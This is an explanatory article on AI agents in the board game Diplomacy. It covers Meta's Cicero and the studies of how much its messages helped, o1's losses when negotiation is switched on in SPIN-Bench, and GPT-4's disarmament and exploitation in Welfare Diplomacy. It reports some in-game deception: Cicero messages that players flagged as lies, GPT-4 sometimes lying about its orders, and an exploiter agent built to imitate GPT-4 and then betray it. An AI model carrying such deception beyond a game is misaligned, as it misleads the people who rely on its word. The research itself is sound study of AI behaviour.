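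Cicero both repeated learned patterns and calculated its moves, and its designers could set the balance between the two. Nobody can adjust a chat model this way, because its learned patterns and its reasoning aren't in separate parts.

### Why a program needs human games

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program can become very strong by playing only against itself. This may not work when players need to cooperate, because copies of a program can develop conventions that humans don't share. For example, the copies might treat an army on the border as an offer of help, while a human neighbour would expect an attack. Bakhtin and colleagues report that a program trained without human games was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but played poorly with several people, even when nobody could send messages.

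A program that only copies people can't play better than they do, and it may learn accidental connections between what players write and how they move.

A program that stays close to human play can still make surprising moves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes Diplodocus, a Meta program that played without messages and combined human games with planning. Playing as Germany, which traditionally relies on armies, it built up a navy early in one game. In another, it moved into an Austrian home centre early on, which players often see as an act of war, and finished in a very strong position.

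### Did talking help Cicero win?

Meta entered Cicero anonymously in 40 online games between August and October 2022. Seven equally good players would average 14.3 per cent of the points each. Cicero averaged 25.8 per cent, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4 per cent. It ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game. These scores don't show how much of Cicero's success came from its moves and how much from its messages.

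In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games in which people took 69 seats and copies of Cicero took the other 99. Cicero won 20 games, compared with the 14 or so it would have won if every seat had been equally likely to win. Under that assumption, it would win 20 or more about 1 per cent of the time, so Cicero was very probably the stronger player.

Cicero was less persuasive than people, however. The researchers had people enter their planned orders before each round of talks, then checked whether they switched to a move someone had suggested. People switched 21.1 per cent of the time when the suggestion came from another person and 10.9 per cent of the time when it came from Cicero. Cicero changed its orders in response to people's suggestions only 8.6 per cent of the time.

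Distrust of machines may explain part of the gap. The players knew a program was taking part, and they became good at spotting it. They marked 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages to them as lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of messages from other people. Yet Cicero seemed to break fewer commitments than people, although only about half of the broken commitments that the automatic measure flagged were real.

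Wongkamjan and colleagues also had seven copies of Cicero play one another in 180 games. Only three of the copies could send messages. Depending on the game, the messages were ordinary text, text limited to game actions, or random messages from old games. The most useful kind gained a player 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did (95 per cent confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8.

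This is good evidence that Cicero's success came more from its strategy than from its messages. But copies of Cicero share a model of how people play, so they can predict one another fairly well without messages. Messages may help more with a human partner, whose plans are harder to predict.

Researchers have since trained language models to choose the moves themselves. *DipLLM* (2025), for example, splits each turn's decision into smaller ones. Before this training, the model gave low probability to important opening moves for England. Its choices were closer to equilibrium play afterwards.

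### Switching messages on for chat models

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPIN-Bench*, compared general-purpose models in Diplomacy with and without negotiation. They divided the seven powers among two to five models and ran one game of each kind for every arrangement. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, lost ground every time the researchers allowed messages. Each cell gives its result without messages, then with them:

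| Models in the game | Powers o1 played | Supply centres | Regions controlled | Attack orders | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Italy, Russia, Turkey | 27 → 15 | 54 → 31 | 20 → 16 | 60% → 75% |
| 3 | Russia, Turkey | 20 → 10 | 37 → 21 | 23 → 5 | 57% → 100% |
| 4 | Russia | 17 → 10 | 37 → 18 | 64 → 12 | 44% → 83% |
| 5 | Germany | 15 → 4 | 36 → 8 | 34 → 12 | 62% → 75% |

Any one of these falls in o1's centre count could be luck, since each compares just two games. But if messages made no difference, o1 would lose centres in all four arrangements only about one time in 16. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo each gained centres in three of the four.

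Yao and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1 in the four-model arrangement. It finished with 16 centres in both games, and its region count rose from 22 to 27. Yao and colleagues report no significant decline, but a single pair of games can't establish that statistically.

o1 clearly knew how to take territory. In a separate test, each model played France against six powers that never moved or built anything. o1 won in 10 years, compared with 8 for a human player and 7 for o1-preview. DeepSeek-R1 still hadn't won after 20 years.

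### Was o1 overloaded, or did it compromise?

With negotiation, o1's orders became more reliable. Its attacks succeeded more often in every arrangement, and the success rate of its moves rose in three and stayed the same in the other. This counts against Yao and colleagues' suggestion that negotiation disrupted o1's planning by giving it too much to think about, since an overloaded player should make more mistakes. The evidence isn't decisive, because a player that attacks only when success is nearly certain will also have a high success rate.

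The fall in the number of orders is weak evidence too, since a power with fewer centres has fewer pieces to order. The ratio of attacks to moves avoids this problem. With four models, o1 gave 40 attack orders per 100 move orders without messages and 16 with them, while GPT-4o's ratio hardly changed. o1's ratio was also lower with messages for three and five models, but not for two.

That pattern fits a player that made peace agreements and kept them. In another game, with six models, Yao and colleagues had a language model label the messages. It found about nine rounds of peaceful messages from o1 for every round that provoked conflict. DeepSeek-R1's messages were split almost evenly, and they think this is why negotiation didn't hurt it. If they are right, o1's willingness to compromise is a likelier reason that negotiation hurt it than the extra work of handling messages, because DeepSeek-R1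 had to read and write messages too.

However, compromise can't explain every model's result. Although o1-preview sent less peaceful messages than GPT-4o, o1-preview fell from 15 centres to 11 in the four-model arrangement, while GPT-4o gained two.

If o1 did compromise, it gained too little in return. Peace with one neighbour is useful when it frees pieces to advance elsewhere, but o1 ended up with less territory overall. When choosing orders, o1 was prompted to seek "absolute domination", so an unclear goal doesn't explain its restraint. Its opponents may also have used the messages to ally against it. Coalitions against the strongest player are normal in Diplomacy, and one would have reduced o1's territory even if o1 had planned perfectly.

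Two experiments would help separate these explanations. Researchers could replace the messages with unrelated text of the same length, which should still hurt o1 if the problem is overload. They could also let o1 negotiate as usual but remove the conversation before it chooses its orders. If it then attacked more, its agreements had been limiting its attacks.

### Rewarding players for disarming

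In standard Diplomacy, one player's gain is always a loss for others, so lasting peace among all seven makes little sense. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changed the scoring so that everyone could gain from peace. Each winter, a player earns Welfare Points equal to its supply centres minus its pieces. A power with five centres and two armies earns three points. The game ends after a fixed number of years with no outright winner, and each player tries to maximise its own total.

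Disbanding an army therefore earns a point every year but leaves territory open to attack. Mukobi and colleagues analysed this trade-off in a simplified game with at least six players. Each player starts with one piece in a home centre and takes a neighbouring neutral centre. The player then earns one point a year, or two after disbanding the piece. Over ten years, each player earns 20 points if everyone disbands in the first winter and 11 if everyone waits until the last.

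Both plans are Nash equilibria, but early disarmament works only if the other players would rebuild and punish anyone who seized an undefended centre. A good player in this game disarms and watches for cheating.

The researchers tested six models from 2023, with seven copies of the same model in each ten-year game. They measured welfare by the geometric mean of the players' points per year, which is zero if any player earns nothing. If the players divided the neutral centres as evenly as possible and disbanded all their units in the first winter, the score would be about 4.8.

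GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 both beat players that chose orders at random, and GPT-4 did best. Mukobi and colleagues report that most of their agents reached high welfare, but also that many did no better than the random players. The claim of successful cooperation depends on the two strongest models.

Even those models were easy to exploit, and a single player could profit at their expense. The researchers built this player to act like GPT-4 until three game years had passed or the other players had only ten pieces left in total. It then switched to a program trained to conquer territory in standard Diplomacy, and near the end it disarmed again to collect points.

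GPT-4 often failed to recognise what was happening. In one game, Germany captured an English home centre when England had no pieces left, and England still praised Germany for "upholding non-aggression pacts". In another, Russia took all of Turkey's centres, and Turkey wrote that it had maximised its points by disbanding.

### Following the new incentives, or leaning towards peace?

The best evidence that GPT-4 responded to the scoring is that it played differently under the two sets of rules. In standard Diplomacy, it moved into occupied provinces, planned attacks on third parties and sometimes lied about its orders. In the welfare games that the researchers examined, it rarely tried to enter occupied territory and never considered attacking anyone. Players also took far fewer centres from one another.

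But GPT-4 was already peaceful under the standard rules. Mukobi and colleagues saw very little conflict compared with human games, and GPT-4 always described its aggressive moves as defensive. The new scoring may have strengthened this peaceful tendency.

The prompt also included strategic advice that models with strong peaceful alliances "might do well to actively disband" some of their forces, along with a warning that they would need some military power to enforce agreements and defend themselves. GPT-4 followed the advice to disarm and largely ignored the warning. Experienced Diplomacy players who read the rules instead predicted an early build-up of forces, agreements to disarm in the middle of the game, and heavy disbanding only near the end, with betrayal still likely.

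Losing to an exploiter doesn't prove that disarming was a mistake, because the gamble can be worth taking. Suppose a power has four centres and two pieces, with five winters left to score. Keeping both pieces earns 2 × 5 = 10 points if they deter every attack. Disbanding both earns 4 × 5 = 20 if nobody attacks, but only 4 if a neighbour takes everything before the second winter. If q is the chance of that attack, disarming is better when

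20(1 − q) + 4q > 10,

or when q is below 62.5 per cent. A player could reasonably disarm next to a neighbour it only half trusted.

GPT-4's messages are stronger evidence than its scores that it didn't adapt to its opponents, because they show that it didn't revise its opinion of a neighbour that had already attacked. It also failed to organise a defence with the other victims. It responded to a structural change in the scoring but not to one in its opponents.

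Mukobi and colleagues also wrote a version of the prompt that could show whether the word "welfare" encouraged disarmament. It renamed the points Oppression Points and said that they measured how much a power had invested in oppressing its citizens, but the best strategy stayed the same. A player following the scoring should disarm just as readily under this prompt, while one drawn to peaceful language might disarm less readily.

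To save money, the researchers tested the full set of prompt changes only on Claude Instant 1.2. With the ordinary wording, it had the lowest welfare of the six models, and no version of the prompt raised it to the level of random play. Because it played poorly under either name for the game, its results do little to explain why GPT-4 disarmed.

Communication had a different effect in Welfare Diplomacy than on o1. Welfare tended to rise with the number of message rounds and was much lower when players couldn't talk. If negotiation makes models more peaceful whatever the scoring, it would help them in Welfare Diplomacy but make them lose territory in the standard game. Testing this would require the same model to play under both sets of rules, with and without messages.

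The 2023 models are also a poor guide to current ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* notes that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas. They might therefore not share GPT-4's leaning towards peace. If a recent model still disarmed for Oppression Points, and rearmed when a neighbour attacked, it would be adapting to both the scoring and its opponents.
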